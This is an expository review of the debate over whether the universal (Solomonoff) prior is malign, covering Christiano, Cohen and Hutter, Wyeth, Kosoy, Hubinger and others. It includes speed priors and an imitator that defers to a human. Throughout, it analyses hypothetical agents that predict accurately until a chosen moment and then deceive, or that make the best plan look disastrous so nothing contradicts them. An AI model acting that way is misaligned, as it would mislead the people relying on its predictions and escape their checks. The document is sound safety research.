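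Cohen also doubts that places with a simple readout rule are good targets for manipulation. If the agents' program gained weight by matching complicated data, its output probably doesn't come from a simple region of their world, because a much shorter program could have produced the bits found there. The output more likely comes from something complicated that the civilization cares about, so manipulating it would require a large sacrifice.

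The agents would also have a reason not to make deliberately false predictions if they believed they existed only because their program kept matching someone's data. A false prediction would end the simulation they live in, so their safest policy would be to carry on as usual. Cohen compares deliberately making such a prediction to suicide.

Christiano answered the symmetry argument with his story of humanity's distant descendants and their signals. The agents are trying to produce one long string, made up of everything the camera has recorded so far followed by the bit they want, rather than just more 1s. Suppose they send it as a stream of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints the opposite of the camera's record, so the data rule it out almost immediately. The programs that survive are the ones in which the agents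 guessed the rule correctly.

The agents therefore don't need to know which rule applies to them, as long as the rules they can exploit have more total weight than the rules that read an ordinary camera. For illustration, Christiano supposes that 2^-1000 of all readout rules read a particular camera, while 2^-600 read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. That would be an advantage of 400 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to choose which data to send. He also compares two ways of storing a recording in the Game of Life. On an ordinary hard drive, it would be an intricate pattern spread over many moving cells, and a rule for reading it would be long. A civilization that understood its own physics could instead write it into a single cell, tick by tick.

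The agents also lose little weight if they are unlikely to try to influence the prediction. A 1% chance of trying takes away less than 7 bits, which hardly reduces their influence if their lead is large. In Christiano's example, a group of agents has 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, which gives them 99.9% of the prediction. If they act only half the time, they still have 500 times its weight and 99.8% of the prediction.

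Cohen answered that no amount of intelligence helps with guessing something unknowable. In his example, a machine has 80 instructions for its output tape, and each might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that the agents can't reduce. He also questioned whether agents with goals would gamble as the scenario requires. A sensible agent offered a certain reward of 0.9 or a coin flip between 0 and 1 takes the certain reward every time. If the scenario only works if the agents make a lucky random choice at each step instead of a sensible one, their goals explain very little of what they do.

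Christiano accepted the limit on guessing but didn't think it affected the comparison. He argued that the rule that reads an ordinary camera is also only one of the possibilities, and probably a less likely one. The agents can ignore the rules they couldn't control anyway and act on many of the others at once. Cohen later partly conceded the point, agreeing that the agents aren't totally ignorant, because writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world makes their program's output more likely to contain it. He still expected their control to be very limited. On the narrower issue of symmetry, Christiano seems to have the better argument, because the long match with past data removes the programs in which the agents guessed wrong. His figures for the share of rules the agents could reach are only illustrations.

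### The rival without agents

Even if the agents could control their output, Cohen argued, a program without agents could imitate important data more simply. A critic had made a similar point to Christiano in 2018: if predicting a string is useful to many people, there should be a simple reason, and that reason should provide a way to compute the string without agents. Christiano replied that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler a place than anywhere else on Earth, only more important. Christiano also objected that a program without agents would need a long description of the prior, but Cohen thought the agents' program would contain just as much overhead. Because advanced life requires a world that can support general computation, Cohen expected worlds that organise themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as worlds that organise themselves into life.

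Cohen defined the saving from the anthropic update as minus the logarithm of the probability that a string drawn at random from the universal prior matters to decision-makers in important worlds. Both kinds of program can make this saving, and both then need bits to pick our data out of the important strings, so those bits cancel when the two are compared. The agents can't avoid needing them by choosing fewer targets. If they ignore 99% of the important strings, they save about 7 bits on each of the others, but there is a 99% chance that they ignore ours. If different civilizations choose different targets, about one in a hundred will choose ours, and the 7 bits are lost.

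This left the two men with a fairly clear test, which Christiano framed as comparing the lengths of two descriptions, "an output channel controlled by agents" and "an important prediction". The agents control every important prediction if the first description is shorter, and almost none if it is more than a few bits longer. Cohen then gave his guesses, each with a range that he thought had an even chance of containing his estimate after another hour of thought.

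| What the program has to settle | Cohen's estimate, bits | Range, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet started its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess well about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a false prediction later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 96 | 47–277 |
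| Program that imitates important data without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

On the central estimates, the program without agents is 66 bits shorter than the one with agents, which gives it about 10^20 times the weight. But if the estimates for the program with agents were all at the low end of their ranges, and those for the program without agents were all at the high end, the program with agents would be 53 bits shorter.

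Christiano observed that the two decisions together take 20 bits, which implies that only one civilization in a million would attempt the scheme. He found that surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He objected more to the first three rows, and proposed replacing them with the shortest program that searches many worlds for some pattern a civilization could have made in order to be found. He considered it extremely likely that this would be simpler than searching for important predictions, because the agents can use whichever pattern is easiest to describe. In response, Cohen lowered his estimate for the third row from 40 bits to 25. His very preliminary guess was that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. With so small a difference, the bits for the agents' decisions could decide the comparison, although Christiano thought that a search for deliberate signals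 would make many of those bits unnecessary.

Cohen developed the objection further with Marcus Hutter, whose account of universal induction with Rathmanner appeared in 2011. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, discuss it as part of a wider case that systems trained to imitate humans are unlikely to cause human extinction. They call Christiano's reasoning the "Cartesian Demon Argument", after Descartes's worry that a demon might be the source of all his experiences. They set out three explanations that a predictor might consider for a set of data about human actions:

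- A direct explanation describes how the Earth works and where on it the data come from.
- An importance-based explanation describes what makes a world important and exploitable, then which of those worlds is the Earth, then where on it the data come from.
- An explanation with agents is the same as the importance-based one, except that it replaces the description of important worlds with simulated beings who choose such a world and broadcast its data.

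A program could draw directly from whatever distribution the beings use to choose what to broadcast, so Cohen and Hutter expect the importance-based explanation to be simpler than the one with agents. They add that intelligence alone wouldn't lead the beings to try the scheme. The beings would also have to be undeterred by the resources it would take, its apparent futility and the impossibility of checking whether it had worked. And if the explanation with agents were the simplest, we should conclude that something like a demon has been feeding us our own experiences.

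They also say that Christiano is wrong, at the start, to suggest that agents might do better because a camera is hard to locate. They argue that the agents have to find the right location too, so the difficulty is the same on both sides. But the anthropic update can still give the agents an advantage over the direct explanation, because they choose only among data that people feed into important predictions. It gives them no advantage over the importance-based explanation, which can be restricted to the same data.

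The main dispute is therefore over how long a definition of "important and exploitable" would be. Cohen and Hutter give no bit count for it, and Christiano gives a reason for thinking it long but no number. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. If he is right, the dispute might continue even if the program lengths were known.

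The table lists the terms on each side. All its figures are guesses except the conversion of a 1% chance into 7 bits.

| Term | Without agents | With agents | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated world | A few hundred bits (Steiner) | 20–30 bits (Christiano); 128 bits, including the output channel (Xu) | Matters only if the totals are close |
| Willingness to try | None | 7 bits for a 1% chance (Christiano); 20 bits, including the later deception (Cohen) | Small |
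| Control of the output | None | 25–40 bits (Cohen); far cheaper than reading a camera (Christiano) | Could decide a close comparison |
| Finding the data directly | About 800 bits, or over 10^8 with quantum branches | Our universe, then one of the important users | Decides whether agents beat the direct program |
| Defining what is important | 30 bits (Cohen); much longer (Christiano) | None, if the agents work it out themselves | Decides whether agents beat the agent-free rival |

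## Formal objections: uncomputability, embeddedness and error bounds

All of these estimates assume that agents inside a program can work out what someone using the universal prior will observe. In an August 2024 post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that they could, for a reason unrelated to bit counts. The post is one of ten listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of this debate.

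### Agents who cannot run the prior

Christiano's agents search other universes for people who make important decisions with the universal prior, and nostalgebraist asked what kind of universe this could be. If the people there use the real prior, their world does something no computer can do, and agents who live inside a computer program can't simulate it. If their world is computable, they must be using some substitute for the prior, and the agents are then studying the substitute. (Steiner's universe with unlimited computing power would help only if it contained an oracle, a device that answers questions no computer can.)

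The argument might still work if the substitute resembled the prior closely enough, but nostalgebraist saw a problem with timing. The agents can influence the substitute only if it runs their program, among many others. So when they simulate a world where someone uses the substitute, the simulation eventually contains a copy of themselves, which runs a copy of the simulation, and so on. Each level runs slower than the one around it, because computation also goes to irrelevant galaxies and irrelevant programs. Suppose the copy runs a thousand times slower than the original, and the substitute reads its output at step 10^12. The agents can't see this happen before step 10^15 of their own history, long after their last chance to change the output. They could try to predict it instead. Guessing that someone will reuse a channel is fairly easy, but to choose what to write there, they would have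 to forecast another world over an enormous stretch of time.

The substitute would also probably favour fast programs, because people need answers within a limited time. A program that has to simulate a whole universe before it prints anything useful is very slow. nostalgebraist concluded that agents can't understand the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and have no influence over the practical methods they can understand.

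One commenter replied that people often manipulate processes they couldn't reproduce. For example, an expert on a ten-person panel that advises a government can guess which signals the officials trust and where the other nine experts are weak, without recreating the government and the panel to test the guess. The commenter accepted that agents gain nothing unless they predict more efficiently than the method that contains them. A method that made the best use of its computing power would therefore be safe, but the methods people build rarely do that. The commenter also thought it reasonable to assume that competent agents would approximate the prior well, and to correct the theory later if all workable approximations turned out to share some bias.

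nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations go badly wrong however small the neglected effect is. Air flowing past a wing forms a thin layer at the surface, and a theory that leaves this layer out gets the forces on the wing wrong, even though the layer occupies almost none of the space. Self-reference could make the universal prior a case of this kind. If the agents had the exact prior, there would be only one prior and one set of programs to think about. If they have an approximation, the people simulated inside it have a coarser one, the people simulated inside that have one coarser still, and the behaviour at the top depends on the whole series. nostalgebraist didn't know whether such a series settles down.

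The commenter gave chess as a counterexample. To choose a move, a chess program has to predict an opponent who is also predicting the program. Programmers handle this by modelling the deeper levels crudely. Even assuming that the players there move at random works quite well. Mathematicians can handle such loops with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, recommend it because it makes an ideal agent and the worlds that agent considers equally hard to compute, and because a computer can approach one such oracle in the limit. Their main reservation is that the approach still describes a reasoner with unlimited computing time.

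Another commenter suspected that the oracle would leave the agents with nothing to send. If they ask which bit they are about to write and then always write the opposite, the only consistent answer is a coin flip. If they write whatever the oracle predicts, every answer is consistent, and nothing determines which one they get. The first commenter replied that consistency can still carry a lot of information. If only 2 of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has supplied 99 bits. Both agreed that the question needed a formal model, which neither of them had.

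Uncomputability alone probably doesn't defeat the argument. As the first commenter noted, one could define a prior over a finite set of programs that all halt, and the set could still include worlds with clever agents. However, Christiano's log-score calculation requires the agents to know the distribution of important data almost exactly, and the objection does undermine that assumption.

nostalgebraist had a separate doubt about motive. Suppose everyone lives inside some program and uses something like the prior to work out which one. The would-be manipulators are then as exposed as their victims, and each would prefer a world where nobody manipulates. Beings who reason alike can expect to reach the same decision, so they might all leave the prior alone. One commenter broadly agreed, but thought that manipulation might still pay if large parts of reality contained powerful beings who used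 the prior naively.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, used to reject Christiano's argument on other grounds. He thought that a sound predictor's probabilities should follow the evidence, so if it assigns substantial probability to being in a simulation whose owners may interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and the predictor has not been attacked. Wyeth partly gave up this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, which he wrote in April 2025 after talking to several researchers at a conference.

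Somebody uses the prior in a universe he calls Predictoria. Adversaria is another simple, computable universe, whose inhabitants simulate universes like Predictoria and alter the simulations just after important decisions. People in Predictoria who suspect they are in one of these simulations might do what Adversaria's inhabitants want, for fear of what those inhabitants would otherwise do to them.

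Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai that the two explanations of Predictoria's observations could be about equally long. Suppose both universes have the same laws and differ only in how they start. The descriptions then have these parts:

- Real Predictoria: the laws, Predictoria's starting state, and a pointer to the planet.
- Simulated Predictoria: the laws, Adversaria's starting state, and a pointer to the simulation.

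Adversaria's technology doesn't lengthen the second description, because it develops on its own once the laws run. Wei Dai adds that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations at once, so that their combined weight would overwhelm the real Predictoria's. A commenter replies that the number of simulations doesn't help in this way. This seems right, because a program has to specify one particular simulation, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain.

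The simulated explanation also has to specify when Adversaria intervenes. Wyeth argues that pivotal moments are ones with short descriptions, and few moments have them. Fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, can be described in fewer than 20 bits. Pivotal moments therefore become rarer over time, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But description lengths grow very slowly, so he thinks the fear of intervention could affect Predictoria for many years, especially around important decisions.

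Wyeth changed his mind because of how the prior treats the predictor itself. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is a physical part of it, such as a brain or a computer, but the universal prior doesn't include this knowledge. Its hypotheses are programs that print observations, and those observations could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust (examples Wyeth credits to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy). The direct explanation therefore needs extra bits to place the sensor on a robot or a brain, while the anthropic update lets Adversaria avoid most of those bits. Wyeth regards this as something like a mistake in the prior, because the direct explanation has to specify a fact that we already know, and he thinks the agents may be able to exploit it.

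He also gives a reason to think the advantage is small. Intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria, so a program that already contains Adversaria's laws can define intelligence in a few more bits. A program without manipulators could include those laws only to define intelligence, then use that definition to point to our planet. This program would be about as long as Adversaria's.

Wyeth compares the whole argument to a proof of God's existence. Someone who believes the mind is separate from the physical world might be surprised to be a thinking being instead of a rock, and conclude that a thinking creator wanted company. Wyeth used to expect the universal predictor to reject this reasoning on grounds of simplicity. He now thinks the predictor would give it more weight than we do, because it would be "surprised" to find itself running inside a robot.

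His remaining doubts are about how much the argument requires. Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power, and they have to care very much about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with the inhabitants of other such universes, without an oracle to help them reason about each other. Predictoria must itself be computable and preferably simple, and its people have to be able to reason about Adversaria. If he had to guess, Wyeth would say the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he isn't sure the question matters for AI.

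Some commenters proposed a defense from decision theory, in which an agent adopts a policy of ignoring anyone who simulates it in order to influence it. The simulators would then have no reason to try. Another commenter answered that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply such a policy, and it gets that model from its prior. If the prior favored a malign hypothesis, the agent would believe, for example, that almost every available action leads to disaster, without recognizing the hypothesis as malign. This reply is strong if the agent trusts its predictor, but weaker if the simulators know about the policy in advance and therefore never start.

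The obvious repair would be to treat the predictor as part of the world, and Wyeth has studied one version of this with Hutter. They start from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which uses a version of the universal prior to choose the actions that earn the most reward. They compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect to be inside the game. They change the model so that a single universal prior covers both the agent's actions and its observations, and the agent has to explain its actions by the same rules as everything else.

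The change creates a new problem, which Wyeth and Hutter demonstrate with a world that repeats each action back to the agent as its next observation. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the modified agent's predictor never properly learns this rule, although a person would spot it at once. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to one restores learning in every deterministic computable world, but whether anything similar works for random worlds is an open problem. The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. Their result therefore shows that the usual guarantees don't automatically carry over to the modified agent, but not that the agent fails in practice.

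### What a limit on total error allows

The theorem that limits the universal predictor's loss covers the total over all bits, so it doesn't rule out the failure to learn copied bits. A predictor can do slightly better than expected on the hard bits and worse on the easy ones. A dispute under Wyeth's post also arises from this difference between the total loss and the loss on particular predictions.

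One commenter there preferred to reason about a computable scheme that gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length and ignores any that run for too long. The usual error bound still holds, so the scheme loses at most about as many extra bits, compared with any fast enough program in the pool, as that program's description length. The commenter therefore saw no reason to distrust it. Another commenter answered that agents with goals also predict very well on average, stay well within the bound, and can wait as long as they like before making a false prediction. This commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules such agents out.

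Suppose the true source has a description length of 1,000 bits, which limits the extra loss to about 1,000 bits. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 2^-10, or about one in a thousand, adds 10 bits of loss, so a hundred errors of this size fit within the limit. Over a million predictions, that is an error rate of 0.01%, which would be excellent if every prediction mattered equally. But a single error may be enough to cause serious harm if that prediction determines whether people switch on a dangerous machine.

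The hundred errors couldn't all come from the same group of agents, though. If the agents' programs together have 2^10 times the weight of the true explanation and all make the same false prediction, the true outcome gets a probability of about 2^-10 and the predictor loses 10 bits. The data then eliminate those programs, and the true explanation dominates. Another error of this size would need a further group that had kept predicting correctly and still outweighed the true explanation by 10 bits. The total loss that malign hypotheses can cause is therefore about equal to their starting lead in bits. A lead of 40 to 60 bits, the figure most favourable to the agents in the comparison based on Xu's byte count, would allow four to six errors of this size, or one error made with far more confidence.

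The theorem only adds up losses on data that arrive, so some errors are never counted. The second commenter mentions that agents could make false predictions about options nobody is likely to choose. If people ask the predictor what would follow from each of ten plans, the agents could make the best plan look disastrous. Nobody would then try that plan, so no data would ever contradict the prediction. This seems a more serious gap than bad timing, since the agents could use it repeatedly without losing any weight.

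The two commenters also disagreed about what the computable scheme would find. A limit on running time excludes programs that simulate our universe, because doing so takes far too much computation. The second commenter expected a brute-force search to find a more efficient method of prediction instead, with its own prior and possibly its own goals. The first doubted this, because a program that runs a second predictor is hardly ever the shortest way to write that predictor. The second replied that a general predictor may still have a shorter description than a moderately complex world. Neither gave a calculation, but the second commenter is right that the theorem doesn't prevent the loss from occurring on the one prediction that matters.

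### Computable replacements need not agree

The scheme with a time limit is one of many ways to replace the ideal predictor with something a computer can run. Neth argues that these replacements need not converge with each other, so the choice between them can matter forever. Universal priors almost always converge because anything with positive probability under one has positive probability under the others, though Sterkenburg points out that their predictions need not converge on every sequence. But Putnam's construction shows that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two computable priors may rule out different sequences.

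Two priors can continue to disagree even when updated on the same data. Suppose one treats every bit as a fair coin flip, while the other gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After twenty 0s in a row, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of 50%, while the second gives it more than 99.9999%. If the 0s continue, the two predictions will never converge. Neth cites a general result by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

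Admitting only approximations that rule out exactly the same things would mean that they all exclude some computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was attractive because it excluded none. Neth also considers the defence that the uncomputable prior is an agent's real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating with it. He replies that a physical agent can plausibly only represent and act on a computable prior, so it isn't clear what would make the uncomputable one really theirs.

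This weakens both sides of the debate about malign hypotheses. Even a proof that agents dominate the ideal prior wouldn't show that they dominate a given approximation, since approximations can differ permanently in which hypotheses they favour. But anyone relying on an approximation also loses the ideal prior's main reassurance, that the true explanation has some weight as long as it is computable. If the approximation excludes the true explanation, the error bound doesn't limit how much worse its predictions are than those of the true explanation.

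### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, take another approach, in which the predictor can hand a decision back to a person. Their imitator learns to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never restarts after a mistake. It has a pool of models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that it updates whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

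1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the models it has kept gives to that action.
3. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

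Suppose two models remain and there are two possible actions, one of them harmful. An honest model gives the harmful action a probability of 0.1%. The other model contains agents who have chosen this moment to deceive, and it gives the harmful action 99.9%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability either model gives it, which is 0.1% for both actions, and asks for help the other 99.8% of the time. When asked, the demonstrator almost certainly chooses the harmless action, and the deceptive model loses nearly all its weight. As long as the honest model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator will usually respond to an attempted deception by asking for help.

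The theorems show when this happens. Let w be the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator. If α is smaller than w, the true model stays among those the imitator keeps, at every step forever, with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The imitator also asks for help less and less often. If there are A possible actions, and one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the cubes, the expected total is at most

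A × (24/w + 12) / α^3

The imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's as long as the true model is among the models it keeps. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the upper bound on its probability can be much higher.

These guarantees hold only if the pool contains the true model. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. The designers also have to set α below w without knowing w, and the paper gives no general method for estimating w. The result about unlikely events also requires the demonstrator and the world to respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. If the pool contains only programs that run in linear time, a computer can run the imitator, but the demonstrator must then be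 equivalent to one of those programs.

In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. The imitator starts with about half a million models and sets α to 10^-14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. At one point, the models it was still considering gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, so it used the lowest, 11%.

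The theorems guarantee far less than this performance. If the half-million models start with equal weights, the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 10^50. With the same numbers, the result about unlikely events is useful only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below 10^-(10^16). The proven bounds therefore explain little of the imitator's good record in the example. The example also contains no model that behaves well for a long time in order to deceive later.

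Christiano objected to safeguards of this kind because malign hypotheses might lead the true model by more than about 30 bits. The size of the lead the imitator can tolerate depends on α. With α at 10^-14, the true model can be about 46 bits behind and still be taken into account. A smaller α tolerates a larger lead, but every further 10 bits multiplies the limit on how many times the imitator asks by about a billion. For a true model with a starting weight of 2^-1000, that limit is more than 10^1,200.

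Cohen and colleagues suggest that the imitator could begin by watching the demonstrator for a while. If many of the wrong models make early mistakes, the true model's weight rises quickly, and the imitator can then use a larger α. They note that this hardly helps when many models agree almost entirely with the true one but each departs from it at a different step. Malign hypotheses would resemble this case, because the agents in them predict correctly until they decide to stop, and watching for longer eliminates only the agents that stop early.

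## Early attempts to extend the argument to computable and learned predictors

Nobody can run the ideal predictor, so the argument matters in practice only if something similar can happen in predictors that people can build. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, published later in 2016, within months of Christiano's original post, mentions that a convolutional neural network (a type often used on images) would have the same problem if it were large enough to run the Game of Life. Steiner denies that approximations of the ideal predictor have the problem.

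A predictor with limited computation might contain agents, because its method of predicting includes a simulated world or a smaller program with goals. It might instead only reason about agents, just as people can wonder whether they live in a simulation without running one. Limiting computation could keep agents out of the predictor, but is much less likely to stop it from reasoning about agents elsewhere.

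### Penalising running time

The civilizations in Christiano's argument need a very long time before they can predict anything useful. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. *The New AI* (2003) restates his basic requirement that the combined probability of all strings no method can compute within t steps should be at most a constant divided by t.

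Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version with a simple formula. A program of length L that takes t steps to print the data gets the weight

2^-L / t

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. In the earlier example with invented lengths, the program with agents was 90 bits shorter than the direct program. Under this speed prior it loses that lead if it runs more than 2^90 times as long, or about 10^27 times.

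The direct program in that example is also very slow, because it simulates a universe too. The speed prior mainly helps programs that predict the camera's surroundings by some shortcut, and only if the shortcut has a reasonably short description. Xu adds that a universe whose inhabitants develop very quickly might still dominate.

A delay before the first output also adds to the running time only once, so its penalty shrinks as the output grows. Suppose a civilization's program runs for 10^30 steps before it prints anything, then prints a bit every million steps, as fast as an ordinary program. After a million bits, it has run about 10^18 times as long as the ordinary program, which is a penalty of 60 bits. After 10^18 bits, the penalty has fallen to 20 bits. Filan and colleagues prove that slow programs eventually contribute almost nothing to the prediction, but only if the ratio of their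 running time to a faster program's keeps growing. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a civilization whose program starts late and then prints as fast as the ordinary one.

Schmidhuber's original speed prior penalizes slow programs with short descriptions less. Filan and colleagues show that it gives a program of length L and running time t a weight of 2^-2L / t, up to a constant factor, so a program that is one bit shorter can run four times as long and have the same weight. A program that is 90 bits shorter than another would therefore have at least as much weight even if it ran up to 2^180 times as long.

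The simpler version predicts nearly as well as the universal prior when the data come from a fast program. Its total log loss on such data is at most L + log t bits. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps to print n bits, the limit after a million bits is 1,040, compared with 1,000 for the universal prior. But this too limits only the total loss, so it still allows a single well-timed false prediction. Speed priors are also impractical. Filan and colleagues prove that both versions are computable, but not in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data).

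### Small circuits and the search inside them

In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Christiano considered a predictor selected only for doing the least computation. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, so the number of gates measures how much computation it does. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his word for an agent that solves the problem for its own reasons and might later stop.

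Paul Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a prediction problem couldn't contain a malign agent. Such an agent has to work out whether predicting well serves its goals. If it does, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and simply predict, without ever deciding to do something else. Christiano had no proof, because the agent's reasoning about its goals might be so intertwined with its useful work that no efficient procedure could separate them. That possibility rules out most of the obvious ways to construct the smaller circuit.

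Christiano didn't think the question mattered much for its own sake, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. Many neural networks, for example, reuse parameters, so a short description can produce a lot of computation. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports his view that networks without this reuse are probably benign. Training has to set separate parameters for every step they perform, which works like a severe penalty on extra computation.

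Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that selecting for speed may not be enough. His examples are tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". The fastest way to handle a great many tasks of this kind may be to do what engineers do, which is to search for a model that fits the training data and then run it. The argument has four steps:

1. Take a collection of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches some average score works by searching for a model and running it.
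2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of the originals at random. A circuit's expected score on the large task is its average score on the originals, so the same circuit is still the smallest.
4. The smallest circuit for the large task therefore behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest model, because looking for fast models could make the search itself slower. Selecting the whole circuit for speed therefore doesn't select for speed in the models it finds. Hubinger expects such a search to favour simple models. He thinks the simplest model that can do a hard task is likely to be a powerful optimiser with a simple goal, and few simple goals are ones people would want it to have.

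One commenter doubted the first step, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognises images themselves, but that such a program would be faster if they had it. The smallest circuit could then have the results of the search built in. Hubinger answered that a table of stored results grows with every new task while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so the table eventually becomes larger than the algorithm. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, and said he would be surprised if anything beat a step-by-step search downhill. The commenter agreed that a table would fail on an unlimited range of inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to be a set of very good built-in heuristics.

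Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and doesn't require the circuit to work by searching, so it would apply to any property a circuit might have. Hubinger proved that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task also has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. He agreed that the proof was very general, and said he had discussed search to make its assumptions plausible. The case against relying on speed is therefore only as strong as those assumptions, for which he gave reasons but no worked example. He concluded that a penalty on running time can't be a complete solution, though it might be part of one.

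The agents in Hubinger's argument are models that a learning process finds because they score well. Unlike Christiano's civilizations, they don't need to live in another universe or know anything about the universal prior.

### The prior implicit in a neural network

In his 2020 post on better priors, Christiano similarly argued that the "wrong" prior implicit in a neural network is a safety problem.

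Christiano starts from the fact that a very broad prior contains programs that act as priors themselves. Just as the shortest program in python^10 usually switches to ordinary Python first, the best way to predict some data may be to set up a better prediction method and use it. He thinks an intelligent agent with enough time to think would have a much better prior than one that draws programs at random. For example, the agent could ignore every world in which it doesn't exist or its choices make no difference. If the agent's description is short compared with how improbable the data are under the original prior, learning will tend to find the agent.

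He had two worries about this. The first was that the agent's goal might be unrelated to prediction, and that it might predict well only while people could check its answers. The second, which doesn't involve deception, was that a learned method might answer checkable questions well but generalise badly to the questions people care about most. AI systems that need those answers would then be at a disadvantage against systems with simpler goals.

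Xu describes this as roughly the 2016 argument applied to neural networks. However, the 2016 argument requires civilizations in other universes that want to influence ours, and a predictor that ignores running time, while the 2020 argument requires only a learning method that is worse at reasoning than something it can learn. The 2020 argument also suggests a different remedy. Christiano wanted to give the original system a prior good enough that no agent inside the system could do better, and he was no longer very interested in ways to contain such agents after they appear.

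He said it was unclear how serious these problems would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance they would matter. The argument depends on comparing the complexity of an agent with the improbability of the data, and he did not estimate either for any actual network. It therefore gives a reason to look for such agents in trained networks, but does not show that training produces them.

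### Predictors that only reason about agents

The 2016 post on benign induction expresses doubt that a speed prior would help. Suppose aliens have filled many planets with copies of life on Earth, which the post calls zoos, and interfere with what happens there. A program that simulated all this would be very slow, but a short, fast program could reason abstractly, without simulating it, about how likely it is that its data come from a zoo. A commenter objected that such a program would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would make it see.

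Kosoy offered a way around this in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. She thought Xu had blamed the strangeness of the universal prior too much, and so had been too hopeful that speed priors, or the difficulty of computing the universal prior, would help. She told a story to show that the danger is more general.

Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. It wants to help whoever summoned it, and it soon understands the world's laws well enough to save it. But it can't explain why it is this being, and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. So it develops a theory of which civilizations arise in universes with simple laws, and what they tend to want. Kosoy calls this metacosmology. The theory gives rough statistics rather than detailed predictions about any one civilization, but these may be all the being needs. The being finds that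 many civilizations would want to simulate a world like this one from the summoned being's point of view, and would store the simulation in parts of their universe that are easy to describe. It concludes that these simulators are its true summoners, and sets out to do what they want.

According to Kosoy, the story depends on three properties of the being:

- It prefers simple explanations.
- It is cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and don't treat it as a part of the world.
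- It can reason well enough to work out metacosmology.

She says in passing that the attack can therefore apply to speed priors and artificial neural networks. She also warns against relying on an AI being too weak to do metacosmology, since that protection disappears as AI improves. Cleo Nardo later used this form of the argument when writing about GPT.

Kosoy explained the second property in an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black. A physicist would never think that the laws of nature change whenever this happens, because nothing in physics singles out that camera. But for a cartesian AI, "all my pixels are black" is a simple event, so a theory in which the laws change at that moment takes only a few extra bits to specify. The same AI needs many bits to describe how ordinary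 physics produces the image on its camera, which gives simulation hypotheses their advantage.

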